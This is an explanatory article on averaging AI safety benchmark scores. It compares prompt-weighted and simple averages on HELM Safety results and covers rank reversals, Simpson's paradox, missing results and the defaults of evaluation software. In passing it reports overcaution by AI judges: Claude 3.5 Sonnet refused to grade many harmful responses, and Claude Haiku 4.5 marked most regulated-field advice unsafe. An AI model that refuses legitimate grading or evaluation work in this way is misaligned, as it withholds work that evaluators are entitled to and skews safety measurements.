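# Weighted and simple averages of AI safety scores across benchmarks of different sizes

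## Safety benchmarks and the two ways to average them

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring a language model's responses to them. The prompts might be requests for help with crimes, with credit for declining, or questions that invite a stereotype, with credit for avoiding it. No single benchmark covers every kind of harm, so organisations often run several, called a suite, and summarise a model's results in one number, called its total.

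The total is usually an average, which has two obvious forms. A weighted average counts every prompt equally, so a benchmark with 50,000 prompts has 500 times the weight of one with 100. In a simple average, the two benchmarks have equal weight. The two averages can differ widely, and the choice between them can change which of two models scores higher.

### From a response to a score

Benchmarks are scored one response at a time. This is easiest with multiple-choice questions, where a program records 1 if the model's choice is correct and 0 if it isn't. Most safety prompts are open-ended, though, so somebody has to read what the model wrote. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models. Three trained annotators read all 3,000 responses, marked each one as unsafe or not, and agreed unanimously on 92% of the responses.

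Having people grade responses is slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use a judge model, a language model that receives the prompt, the response and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this method early on in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, and reworded the judge's question to suit the type of harm. For example, when the prompt concerned crime, they asked whether the response broke any law.

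Automatic judges make mistakes and disagree with each other. Vidgen and colleagues checked five automatic methods against their annotators' labels. The widely used Perspective API matched the labels 72% of the time, and the best method, a prompt to GPT-4, matched them 89% of the time. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judge models the same responses. The judges agreed fairly closely on violent content but differed widely on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most of the responses in those fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. A score from a judge model therefore depends partly on which judge the evaluator picked.

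A benchmark's score is the average of the scores for individual responses. Here it runs from 0 to 1, and higher means safer. Some benchmarks report the opposite, such as the share of unsafe responses or of successful attacks, and an evaluator has to subtract those figures from 1 before averaging. For most benchmarks, the score is a pass rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. A score of 0.95 on such a benchmark means that 95% of the responses passed, but it doesn't show how bad the other 5% were.

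### Why suites exist, and what one of them contains

Without an agreed suite, developers choose which benchmarks to report. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues noted in *HELM Safety* that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them as of March 2024. When two developers report different benchmarks, readers have almost nothing to compare. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created the HELM Safety suite to try to fix this. At launch, it ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models, published the results, and took the mean of the five scores as each model's total.

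The demand for one number comes largely from people who have to compare many models or companies at once. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used HELM Safety's results as an indicator in comparing AI companies. In the figures it retrieved in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a total of 0.98 and xAI's Grok-4 had 0.84. A single total is far easier to read than five benchmark scores, but it hides differences between them, such as Grok-4 scoring at least 0.92 on four benchmarks and 0.40 on the fifth.

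The five benchmarks test rather different things:

- BBQ, by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers multiple-choice questions about people from different groups.
- AnthropicRedTeam, which draws on Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tests whether a model stays harmless when it faces prompts from conversations in which people were trying to provoke bad behaviour.
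- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model refuses requests for plainly harmful help, for example with cybercrime, chemical weapons or disinformation.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), tests for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request (such as how to kill a Python process), and sets the harmless prompts against unsafe lookalikes.
- SimpleSafetyTests tests whether a model turns down blunt requests in five areas of severe harm, among them suicide and child abuse.

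At launch, HELM Safety used answer matching for BBQ and averaged the scores from two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, for the other four benchmarks. The project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The old results remain public and make a good worked example because the five benchmarks differ widely in size.

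### Why the sizes differ

| Benchmark | Source of the prompts | Full set | Prompts in HELM Safety v1.17.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Templates that a program fills in | 58,492 | 999 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Crowdworkers' conversations with models | 38,961 | 995 |
| HarmBench | The benchmark's authors | 510 (400 text-only) | 400 |
| XSTest | The benchmark's authors | 450 | 450 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | The benchmark's authors | 100 | 100 |

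BBQ is large because a program generated its questions from 325 templates that Parrish and colleagues wrote by hand. Each template describes a situation with two people in it and leaves slots for the groups they belong to. For example, one organiser of a book club is 78 and the other is 22, and the question is which of them was forgetful. Each filled template gives four questions, because the text either includes or omits the fact needed to answer, and the question has a negative form (who was forgetful?) and a non-negative one (who was not?). Swapping the two people doubles the number, and substituting other groups raises it further. The religion templates draw on 11 labels. A single template yields between 8 and 200 questions.

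The size of AnthropicRedTeam reflects how its data were collected. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to attack several language models in conversation, and about 50 of those workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Nearly half of the conversations (17,739) targeted one model because the researchers needed that data to train another model that rates how harmless a response is.

The three small benchmarks are small because people wrote and checked them prompt by prompt. SimpleSafetyTests has 20 prompts for each of five harm areas. One author drafted them, the others edited them over several rounds, and at least three people checked each prompt in the final version. XSTest has 25 harmless prompts for each of ten types, plus 200 unsafe contrasts. HarmBench condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a summary and then devised behaviours that would break laws or widely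 held norms.

The same pattern holds well beyond these five. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found that the 42 with at most 1,000 entries tend to be narrow tests that their creators wrote themselves, while the 21 with at least 100,000 entries mostly came from templates or language models. The smallest dataset had 40 prompts, and the largest had 21.5 million, which a program had built from individual answers to a survey about values.

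A benchmark's size is a poor guide to how serious a harm is. Vidgen and colleagues chose their five harm areas partly for severity, and theirs is the smallest benchmark in the suite. Size also doesn't reflect how often people make a given kind of request. Yu and colleagues took prevalence figures for four categories of harmful request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The figures ranged from about 0.05% of queries for self-harm to about 6% for the most common category. None of the five benchmarks bases its size on such figures. A larger benchmark can measure a model's score more precisely, but that doesn't make the harm more important.

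As the last column of the table shows, HELM Safety does not run the two largest benchmarks in full. Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page, which presents response-level data from version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard, lists 999 questions. The same site's pages list 995 prompts for *Anthropic Red Team*, 400 for *HarmBench*, 450 for *XSTest* and 100 for *SimpleSafetyTests*. HarmBench's count has changed since the launch announcement, which gave 321. Anyone who weights by size has to decide which size to use, and a cap that an evaluator chose to save money is no better a guide to importance than the full count.

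### The two formulas

Let a suite have K benchmarks. Write s_k for the model's score on benchmark k and n_k for the number of prompts in it. The simple average is

simple average = (1/K) Σ s_k

and the prompt-weighted average is

prompt-weighted average = Σ n_k s_k / Σ n_k

where each sum runs over all K benchmarks. The nominal weight of a benchmark, meaning the weight that the formula gives it, is 1/K in the first case and n_k / Σ n_k in the second.

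The prompt-weighted average is the mean score over all the prompts in the suite, regardless of which benchmark each came from. If x_ki is the score of the response to prompt i of benchmark k, then the benchmark score is the mean s_k = (1/n_k) Σ x_ki, so n_k s_k is the sum of the response scores on that benchmark. Adding n_k s_k over all the benchmarks and dividing by Σ n_k, the number of prompts in the suite, therefore gives the mean over all the responses. Here n_k must be the number of prompts that the evaluator ran and scored. For BBQ in HELM Safety's results, that is 999 rather than 58,492, the size of the full dataset.

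Suppose a model is tested on a suite of two benchmarks and scores 95% on one with 9,000 prompts and 40% on the other, which has 100. It passes 8,550 prompts on the first and 40 on the second, for a total of 8,590 out of 9,100, so its prompt-weighted average is 94.4%. Its simple average is (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5%.

Both figures are correct arithmetic on the same responses, but they differ in how much the small benchmark can move the total. If the model had failed all 100 of the small benchmark's prompts, the prompt-weighted average would be 94.0%, and if it had passed all 100, the average would be 95.1%. The simple average would range from 47.5% to 97.5% between the same two cases. It gives each prompt in the small benchmark 90 times the weight of each prompt in the large one.

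The two averages agree when all the benchmarks have the same number of prompts, or when the model scores the same on all of them. Otherwise, the prompt-weighted average is higher if the model tends to do better on the larger benchmarks, and lower if it tends to do worse on them.

The same choice arises within a single benchmark that reports results by category. Sun and colleagues collected prompts for 14 types of safety problem, from 162 for prompt leaking (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) to 1,070 for ethics and morality. They scored each type separately and took the simple average, which gives each type a weight of 7.1%. Weighting by prompt count would have given prompt leaking 1.8% and ethics and morality 12.0%. A simple average is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how someone divided the material into types or benchmarks.

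### Micro-average and macro-average

Many papers call the prompt-weighted average the micro-average or pooled average, and the simple average the macro-average or unweighted mean. The name "micro-average" can confuse newcomers because large benchmarks dominate this average. "Micro" refers to the unit that gets equal weight, here the single prompt.

The terms "macro-average" and "micro-average" come from research on searching and sorting documents. Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of text classification*, a textbook chapter, illustrates them with the precision of two classifiers, which is the share of each classifier's "yes" decisions that are right. One is right in 10 of 20 "yes" decisions, a precision of 0.5, and the other in 90 of 100, a precision of 0.9. The macro-average is the simple mean, 0.7, while the micro-average pools the decisions to give 100/120, or 0.83. Weighting the precisions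 by the number of documents sorted would also give 0.7, because each classifier sorted 1,000. Weighting them by their denominators, 20 and 100, gives the micro-average. The denominator of a plain pass rate is the number of prompts, so weighting by prompts gives the micro-average, but this is not necessarily true for precision or measures built on it. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security tools for language models, uses one such measure, the F1 score, and computes its micro-average from pooled counts.

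Early researchers used both averages. In *Evaluating Text Categorization* (1991), Lewis observed that those who tested search systems favoured macro-averaging, partly because it gives each user's query equal weight, while those who tested systems for sorting texts into categories had usually micro-averaged. Lewis argued that the choice should depend on what the categories are for. If a company uses them to route documents to its divisions and considers the divisions equally important, the macro-average is more informative. The micro-average fits better if people will search for each category about as often as it occurs in the documents.

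## How benchmark size changes scores and rankings

Anyone can recompute a suite's total with different weights if the evaluator has published the individual benchmark scores. HELM Safety's leaderboard publishes them, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute tabulated six models' scores from version 1.16.0 of the leaderboard. All six models date from 2025 and have newer successors, but each has a score on all five benchmarks, so they can still illustrate the arithmetic.

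### Three totals from the same scores

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Simple average | Weighted by prompts run | Weighted by full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.975 |
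| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 | 0.918 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 | 0.896 | 0.964 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 | 0.877 | 0.946 |

The simple average is HELM Safety's own total, here with a third decimal. The next column weights each benchmark by the number of prompts that HELM Safety runs, from 999 for BBQ down to 100 for SimpleSafetyTests. (Those counts come from version 1.17.0, one release later than the scores.)

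The last column uses the full benchmark sizes that Kaiyom and colleagues gave at launch. Because HELM Safety runs only part of the two large benchmarks, this column estimates what a pooled average would be if the models did as well on the unused prompts as on the used ones. Using HarmBench's later count of 400 instead of the 321 at launch would change each total by less than 0.001.

Grok-4's total changes the most. It is 0.84, 0.88 or 0.95, depending on the weights, with the same HarmBench score of 0.40. When benchmarks are weighted by their full size, HarmBench has about 0.3% of the weight, so the total would be about 0.95 even if Grok-4 had scored 0 or 1 on it. In the simple average, raising that score from 0 to 1 would raise the total by 0.20.

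Size weighting also brings these six models' totals closer together. The best and worst totals are 0.144 apart on the simple average, 0.102 apart when weighted by prompts run, and 0.039 apart when weighted by full benchmark size. Someone who saw only the full-size totals might conclude that the models are about equally safe.

### A cap on prompts is also a choice of weights

Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, a guide to rerunning HELM's evaluations, sets a maximum of 1,000 prompts per benchmark for HELM Safety, which is why the suite runs about 1,000 BBQ questions. The maximum is 10,000 on HELM's leaderboard for AIR-Bench, another safety benchmark, and 100 on its ToRR leaderboard.

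A cap on prompts per benchmark determines the nominal weights in a prompt-weighted average but doesn't affect those in a simple average. With a cap of 100, all five HELM Safety benchmarks would have 100 prompts each, so the two averages would be equal. As the cap rises, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam come to account for most of the weight in the prompt-weighted average.

One way to measure this is the effective number of benchmarks:

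K_eff = 1 / Σ w_k²

Here w_k is the nominal weight of benchmark k, and the weights sum to 1. K_eff is K if all K benchmarks have equal weight, 1 if one benchmark has all the weight, and 2 if two benchmarks split all the weight evenly. In the earlier example of two benchmarks with 9,000 and 100 prompts, K_eff is 1.02, so the smaller benchmark barely counts toward the average.

The table below shows what different caps would do to three of the models, assuming that their benchmark scores stayed the same.

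| Cap per benchmark | Effective number of benchmarks | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.838 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| None | 2.0 | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.946 |

At full size, the weights in a five-benchmark suite are as concentrated as those in a two-benchmark suite. K_eff reflects only the nominal weights, not whether two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing or whether all the models score alike on one of them.

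The cap also affects which model ranks higher. Llama 4 Maverick leads DeepSeek R1 at a cap of 1,000, and R1 leads at 10,000. On the published scores, they would tie at a cap of about 4,300, though this estimate is rough because the scores have only two decimals. An evaluator who picks a cap to fit a budget probably doesn't consider where the ranking changes.

### Rank reversals

A rank reversal occurs when changing only the weights or the combining rule changes which of two models scores higher. For example, Maverick scores higher than R1 on the simple average (0.906 to 0.866), but R1 scores higher when benchmarks are weighted by their full size (0.964 to 0.949).

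With the benchmarks at full size, R1's weighted average is 0.015 higher than Maverick's, even though Maverick scores higher on four of the five benchmarks. Maverick leads by 0.19 on HarmBench, by 0.02 on both AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest, and by 0.01 on SimpleSafetyTests. R1 leads only on BBQ, by 0.04, but BBQ has 59.5% of the weight, so that lead adds 0.024 to R1's average relative to Maverick's. Maverick's lead on AnthropicRedTeam offsets 0.008 of this, and its lead on HarmBench offsets less than 0.001.

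Rounding can't explain this reversal. A score published to two decimals can be off by up to 0.005, so the difference between two models' totals can be off by up to 0.01 under any weights that sum to 1. Maverick's lead of 0.040 and R1's lead of 0.015 are both larger than that.

The other swap in the table is less certain. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.012 on the simple average, while Claude leads by 0.008 when benchmarks are weighted by their full size. Rounding could account for Claude's lead. Both swaps would also need error bars, since each score comes from a limited number of prompts.

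Small leads are common on HELM Safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, most models released in 2024 and 2025 have totals between 0.90 and 0.98. With so many models in such a narrow range, a change in weights that moves a total by 0.02 or 0.03 can easily reorder them.

More recent scores give a bigger reversal. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has HELM Safety results for eight newer models, retrieved on May 31, 2026. Seven of them have usable scores on every benchmark:

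| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Simple average | Weighted by prompts run | Weighted by full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
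| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.736 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.812 | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.806 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.672 | 0.590 | 0.447 |

GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranks fifth of the seven models on the simple average but first when benchmarks are weighted by their full size. It has the lowest score in the group on XSTest (0.46) and on SimpleSafetyTests (0.81), which consists of blunt requests about severe harms. Those two benchmarks together have about 0.6% of the weight, while BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, where GLM's results are near-perfect, have 99%. GLM's weighted average is 0.023 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, in second place, which is again more than rounding could produce.

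The order can change even when benchmarks are weighted by the number of prompts HELM Safety runs, under its cap of 1,000, rather than by their full size. Grok 4.3 beats GLM 5.1 on the simple average, 0.874 to 0.812, but GLM 5.1 wins on this weighted average, 0.880 to 0.818.

### What has to be true for size to matter

The two averages can be close even when benchmarks differ in size. GPT-5's three totals are within 0.004 of each other, although its benchmarks are exactly as unequal in size as Grok-4's. A simple formula for the difference between the averages explains why.

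Let s̄ be the simple average of a model's K benchmark scores. Then

weighted average − simple average = Σ w_k s_k − Σ s_k / K = Σ (w_k − 1/K) s_k

The weights sum to 1, so the terms (w_k − 1/K) sum to zero. Subtracting the constant s̄ from every score therefore changes nothing:

Σ (w_k − 1/K) s_k = Σ (w_k − 1/K)(s_k − s̄) = K × cov(w, s)

The last step holds because 1/K is the average weight, and a covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. (This covariance divides by K, not K − 1.) A positive covariance means the model tends to do better on larger benchmarks.

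Each benchmark's term is its contribution to the gap between the weighted and simple averages. With the benchmarks at full size, Grok-4's weighted average is 0.108 higher than its simple average. HarmBench contributes 0.086, because its weight is 0.197 below average and Grok-4's score on it is 0.438 below the model's mean. BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam add 0.040 and 0.024, because both have above-average weights and Grok-4 scored above its mean on them. XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests subtract 0.026 and 0.016, because Grok-4 did well on them and weighting by size removes nearly all their weight.

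The covariance can also be split into three factors:

gap = r × σ_s × √(K / K_eff − 1)

Here r is the correlation between weights and scores, and σ_s is the standard deviation of the model's benchmark scores. The square root is K times the standard deviation of the weights, rewritten using K_eff. It is 0 when the weights are equal, 0.60 for the prompts that HELM Safety runs, and 1.25 for the benchmarks at full size.

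If any one of the factors is zero, the weighted and simple averages are equal. GPT-5's scores have a standard deviation (σ_s) of only 0.012, so the gap between its averages at full size could not exceed 0.015, whatever the correlation between benchmark size and score. Grok-4's standard deviation is 0.22, which allows a gap of up to 0.27. Its correlation is about 0.40, so the actual gap is 0.108.

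Weighting by benchmark size can raise or lower a model's total score. It raised the totals of most of the 2025 models, whose worst benchmark was usually HarmBench. In the 2026 scores, it raised GLM 5.1 by 0.18 but lowered Mistral Large 2512 by 0.23, because Mistral's worst result was on BBQ, the largest benchmark.

In some suites, the choice of average hardly matters. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for AI models of DNA, has 100 tasks in 13 categories. The paper compares an average that weights every task equally with one that weights every category equally. Across 40 models, the two averages differ by 0.009 on a typical model, and their rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the orderings are identical. For the simple and full-size totals, the correlation is 0.89 for the six 2025 models and 0.50 for the seven from 2026. There is no reason to expect *GENEB*'s result to carry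 over to a safety suite with one benchmark 585 times the size of another.

Because the gap is cheap to compute, it makes a useful diagnostic. *Gate AI* reports both averages, and treats a large gap as a sign of differences between data sources that deserve a closer look. *RePolicy* (2026), which tests safeguards for AI agents on six benchmarks of 289 to 2,653 examples, gives each benchmark equal weight in its total and records a pooled score as a check. (Both use F1 scores, so the identity above doesn't apply exactly.)

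A large gap between the weighted and simple averages shows that a model's scores differ across benchmarks, but a small gap can occur whether or not they do. Suppose a suite has two benchmarks with 1,000 prompts and two with 100, and a model scores 0.9 on one benchmark of each size and 0.3 on the other. The averages are equal, at 0.6, because size and score are uncorrelated, yet the model does badly on half the benchmarks.

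### When a reversal is impossible

Some comparisons hold under any weights. For models A and B, let d_k be A's score on benchmark k minus B's. If both totals use the same weights, then

total of A − total of B = Σ w_k d_k

Suppose A scores at least as high as B on every benchmark. Then no d_k is negative, and since no weight is negative either, the weighted sum of the d_k can't be negative. A's total is therefore at least as high as B's whichever weights the evaluator picks, and strictly higher if A leads on any benchmark with positive weight.

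If models A and B each lead on at least one benchmark, the choice of weights can put either model first. The simplest way to do this is to give nearly all the weight to a benchmark where the chosen model leads.

The six 2025 models form 15 pairs. In five pairs, one model scores at least as high as the other on every benchmark when scores are rounded to two decimals. GPT-5 beats Maverick, R1 and Grok-4 in this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Grok-4. Each of GPT-5's three wins includes a tie on one benchmark, where rounding could hide a small loss. The order of the other ten pairs depends on the weights.

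Most of those ten would reverse only under rather extreme weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trails Grok-4 only on XSTest, by 0.01, so XSTest would need almost all the weight for Grok-4 to rank higher. Switching from the simple average to full-size weights reverses only two.

The covariance identity gives the exact condition for a change of weights to reverse the order of two models. If A leads B by d̄ on the simple average, its lead under weights w is d̄ + K × cov(w, d). The order reverses when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than d̄. For Maverick and R1, d̄ is 0.040 and the second term at full size is −0.055, so the order reverses. A reversal requires benchmark size to be related to the difference between the two models' scores, not just to either model's scores. If two models score equally badly on a benchmark, changing its weight moves both totals, but the benchmark still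 adds nothing to the gap between them.

Weights tend to matter more when models change order more often from one benchmark to another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares 26 small language models on five safety benchmarks. Rankings varied substantially across AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and were more stable on SimpleSafetyTests and BBQ. If an evaluator combined scores from the first three, the order of many pairs of models would depend on the weights.

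### Simpson's paradox

The guarantee for a model that leads everywhere requires both models' totals to use the same weights. This can fail without anyone choosing different weights, because a prompt-weighted average takes its weights from the number of prompts each model answered. Suppose that two models ran on different mixes of the same two benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | All prompts |
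|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 940 of 1,100 (85%) |
| Model B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 595 of 1,100 (54%) |

Model B does better on both benchmarks, but its pooled score is 31 points lower because it answered mostly hard prompts, while Model A answered mostly easy ones. Benchmark 1 has 91% of the weight in A's pooled score and 9% in B's.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests whether language models can spot statistical traps, gives a medical example in which a drug looks beneficial across all patients but is harmful within each age group. Age in that example corresponds to the choice of benchmark here.

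The simple average avoids the problem in the table because each benchmark counts for half, no matter how many prompts the model answered. It gives Model A 65% and Model B 72.5%. A prompt-weighted average would also avoid the problem if the evaluator fixed one set of weights in advance and applied it to both models.

Scoring failures can leave models' pooled averages covering different mixes of benchmark prompts. While choosing judge models for HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to grade harmful responses. It graded only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench responses, while GPT-4o graded all of them. The refusals were concentrated among the most harmful responses. If an evaluator dropped ungraded responses, the weakest models would lose prompts on their worst benchmark, reducing that benchmark's weight in their pooled averages. Their scores on that benchmark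 would probably rise too, which would also raise their simple averages.

Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The combined results showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts the models got significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if a model answers the same questions before and after training, each part has the same weight in the average both times, and the average can't improve unless some part does. In that case, a gain in one context is offsetting a loss in another. The practical advice is still to check the scores for each kind of bias and each context separately.

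### Missing results

A missing benchmark creates the same problem for simple averages, because averaging only the available scores gives that benchmark a weight of zero for the model without a result and 1/K for the others. If Model A in the table above had no result on Benchmark 2, its simple average would be 90%, well above B's 72.5%.

Future of Life Institute lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, the eighth model in the 2026 HELM Safety results, with a BBQ score of 0.00 and an average of 0.87. That average matches the mean of the other four scores, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Each BBQ question offers three answers, so guessing should score about 0.33, and a zero probably reflects a fault in the run. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the 0.87 then isn't comparable with other models' five-benchmark averages.

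DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a published average of 0.80, appears to trail Gemini 3.1 Pro only because the two models' averages cover different benchmarks. On the four benchmarks included in Gemini's average, DeepSeek averages 0.885 and Gemini 0.873. If Gemini's zero on the fifth benchmark is included, DeepSeek still leads, by 0.81 to 0.70.

The same index has a second example, from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, which averages six measures. Lower scores are safer. Qwen3.6 Max Preview averages 56.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 57.7, so Qwen appears safer. But Qwen has no result for Agent Red Teaming, which tests whether attackers can make an AI agent misbehave, while Gemini's average includes its score of 68.0 on that test, its second worst. On the five measures that both models have, Gemini does better, averaging 55.6 to Qwen's 56.3.

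Comparing models only on the benchmarks they share removes the mismatch but ignores a result that one of them has. Another option is to calculate the missing score Qwen would need to keep its lead over Gemini on all six measures, which is less than 64.5 on Agent Red Teaming. Of the seven models with a result, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored that low. If Qwen's result could be anything from 0 to 100, its six-measure average could be anything from 46.9 to 63.6, so the available scores aren't enough to tell which model is safer on this suite.

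## How leaderboards, evaluation software and developers compute their totals

Many published totals come without a formula. In some cases the evaluator may have accepted the software's default rather than choosing a formula. To find out which average was used, readers can check that default, look for a stated rule, or try to recompute the total from the benchmark scores.

### Software defaults

The research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source program for running language models on benchmarks. According to its *Groups & Benchmarks* documentation, users can gather several benchmarks into a group and ask for one score. The setting weight_by_size is on by default, so the program computes the prompt-weighted average. Turning it off gives the simple average. The program computes a group total only if the user names a metric to aggregate and every benchmark in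 the group reports that metric.

The default of pooling all questions suits the documentation's own example, MMLU, a knowledge test split into 57 subjects. It treats the subjects as one long exam, so a subject with 200 questions counts four times as much as one with 50. The same default applies to a suite of safety benchmarks, even though they are separate tests.

The grouped view in Braintrust, a commercial evaluation platform, takes a simple mean of each experiment's average, however many examples each experiment has. Braintrust's *Understanding Experiment Score Aggregation* calls the resulting comparisons inaccurate when datasets differ in size, and supplies a database query for the weighted average. "Inaccurate" is fair if the experiments sample the same kind of data, because weighting by size then gives a better estimate of one underlying rate, but it is too strong for benchmarks that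 measure different harms, which have no single rate to estimate. Braintrust allows for this by recommending the simple average when each experiment should have equal influence.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can compute either a weighted or a simple average. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a function called grouped(), which computes a score for each category of prompts and an overall value labelled "all". By default, the overall value weights every prompt equally. With the option all="groups", it is the mean of the category scores. The label is the same in both cases unless someone renames it, so a reader needs the evaluation code to tell which average was used.

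The table below applies these settings to two of the 2026 models from the previous section, using the number of prompts that HELM Safety runs. It assumes the evaluator has put the five benchmarks in one group and given them a common metric.

| Software | Setting | Average | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Default | Prompt-weighted | 0.818 | 0.880 |
| lm-evaluation-harness | weight_by_size off | Simple | 0.874 | 0.812 |
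| Inspect | Default | Prompt-weighted | 0.818 | 0.880 |
| Inspect | all="groups" | Simple | 0.874 | 0.812 |
| Braintrust | Grouped view | Simple | 0.874 | 0.812 |

Two teams could therefore have identical responses and identical grades, leave every setting alone, and disagree about which model is safer.

Defaults also determine how ungraded responses affect the total. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves a response out of the metrics if the judge model fails to grade it. However, pattern-matching scorers mark an answer incorrect if the tested model doesn't use the required format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, once failed to grade 27% of the HarmBench responses. Leaving out that share would lower HarmBench's weight in a pooled HELM Safety total from 13.6% to 10.3%.

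A third default determines which number people see first. Inspect's log viewer shows one headline figure per evaluation, which is the first metric of the first score unless the evaluator specifies otherwise. UK AISI warns that this can highlight the wrong number, for instance if a scorer lists the standard error before the accuracy. When a model answers each prompt several times, the headline also depends on how Inspect combines the attempts. It takes their mean by default, but an evaluator can choose the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, or that all of them do. If a model responds safely 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts is safe is almost 100%, while the chance that all five are safe is 77%.

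### Safety leaderboards

When HELM Safety launched, Kaiyom and colleagues said that its total is the simple average of its five scores. For each of the six 2025 models, that average rounds to the published total.

Recomputing the totals can also identify an unstated averaging rule, and the models whose scores vary most across benchmarks are the best ones to start with. Because scores and totals are both rounded to two decimals, a correct recomputation can be off by up to 0.01. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, the prompt-weighted average is also within 0.01 of the published total, so their scores don't show which rule HELM Safety uses. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 are much more uneven, and their prompt-weighted averages are about 0.03 to 0.04 above the published totals. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so HELM Safety doesn't weight by prompts.

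The testing platform aiXamine, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, groups its tests into "services", such as Safety Alignment and Over Refusal, and gives each service a score. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, called each service score an average but didn't specify the weights. In a second paper with the same short title, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) specified the arithmetic mean of the tests. The platform's online documentation states only that the safety score "aggregates the scores across the different tests".

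The choice matters a great deal here. In the 2025 version, the Fairness & Bias service had three tests:

| Test | What it covers | Prompts | Weight in a simple average | Weight by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenderCARE | Gender bias in language | 103,854 | 33.3% | 99.0% |
| Disparagement | Salary predictions for different groups | 810 | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Preference | Favouring particular ideologies or lifestyles | 240 | 33.3% | 0.2% |

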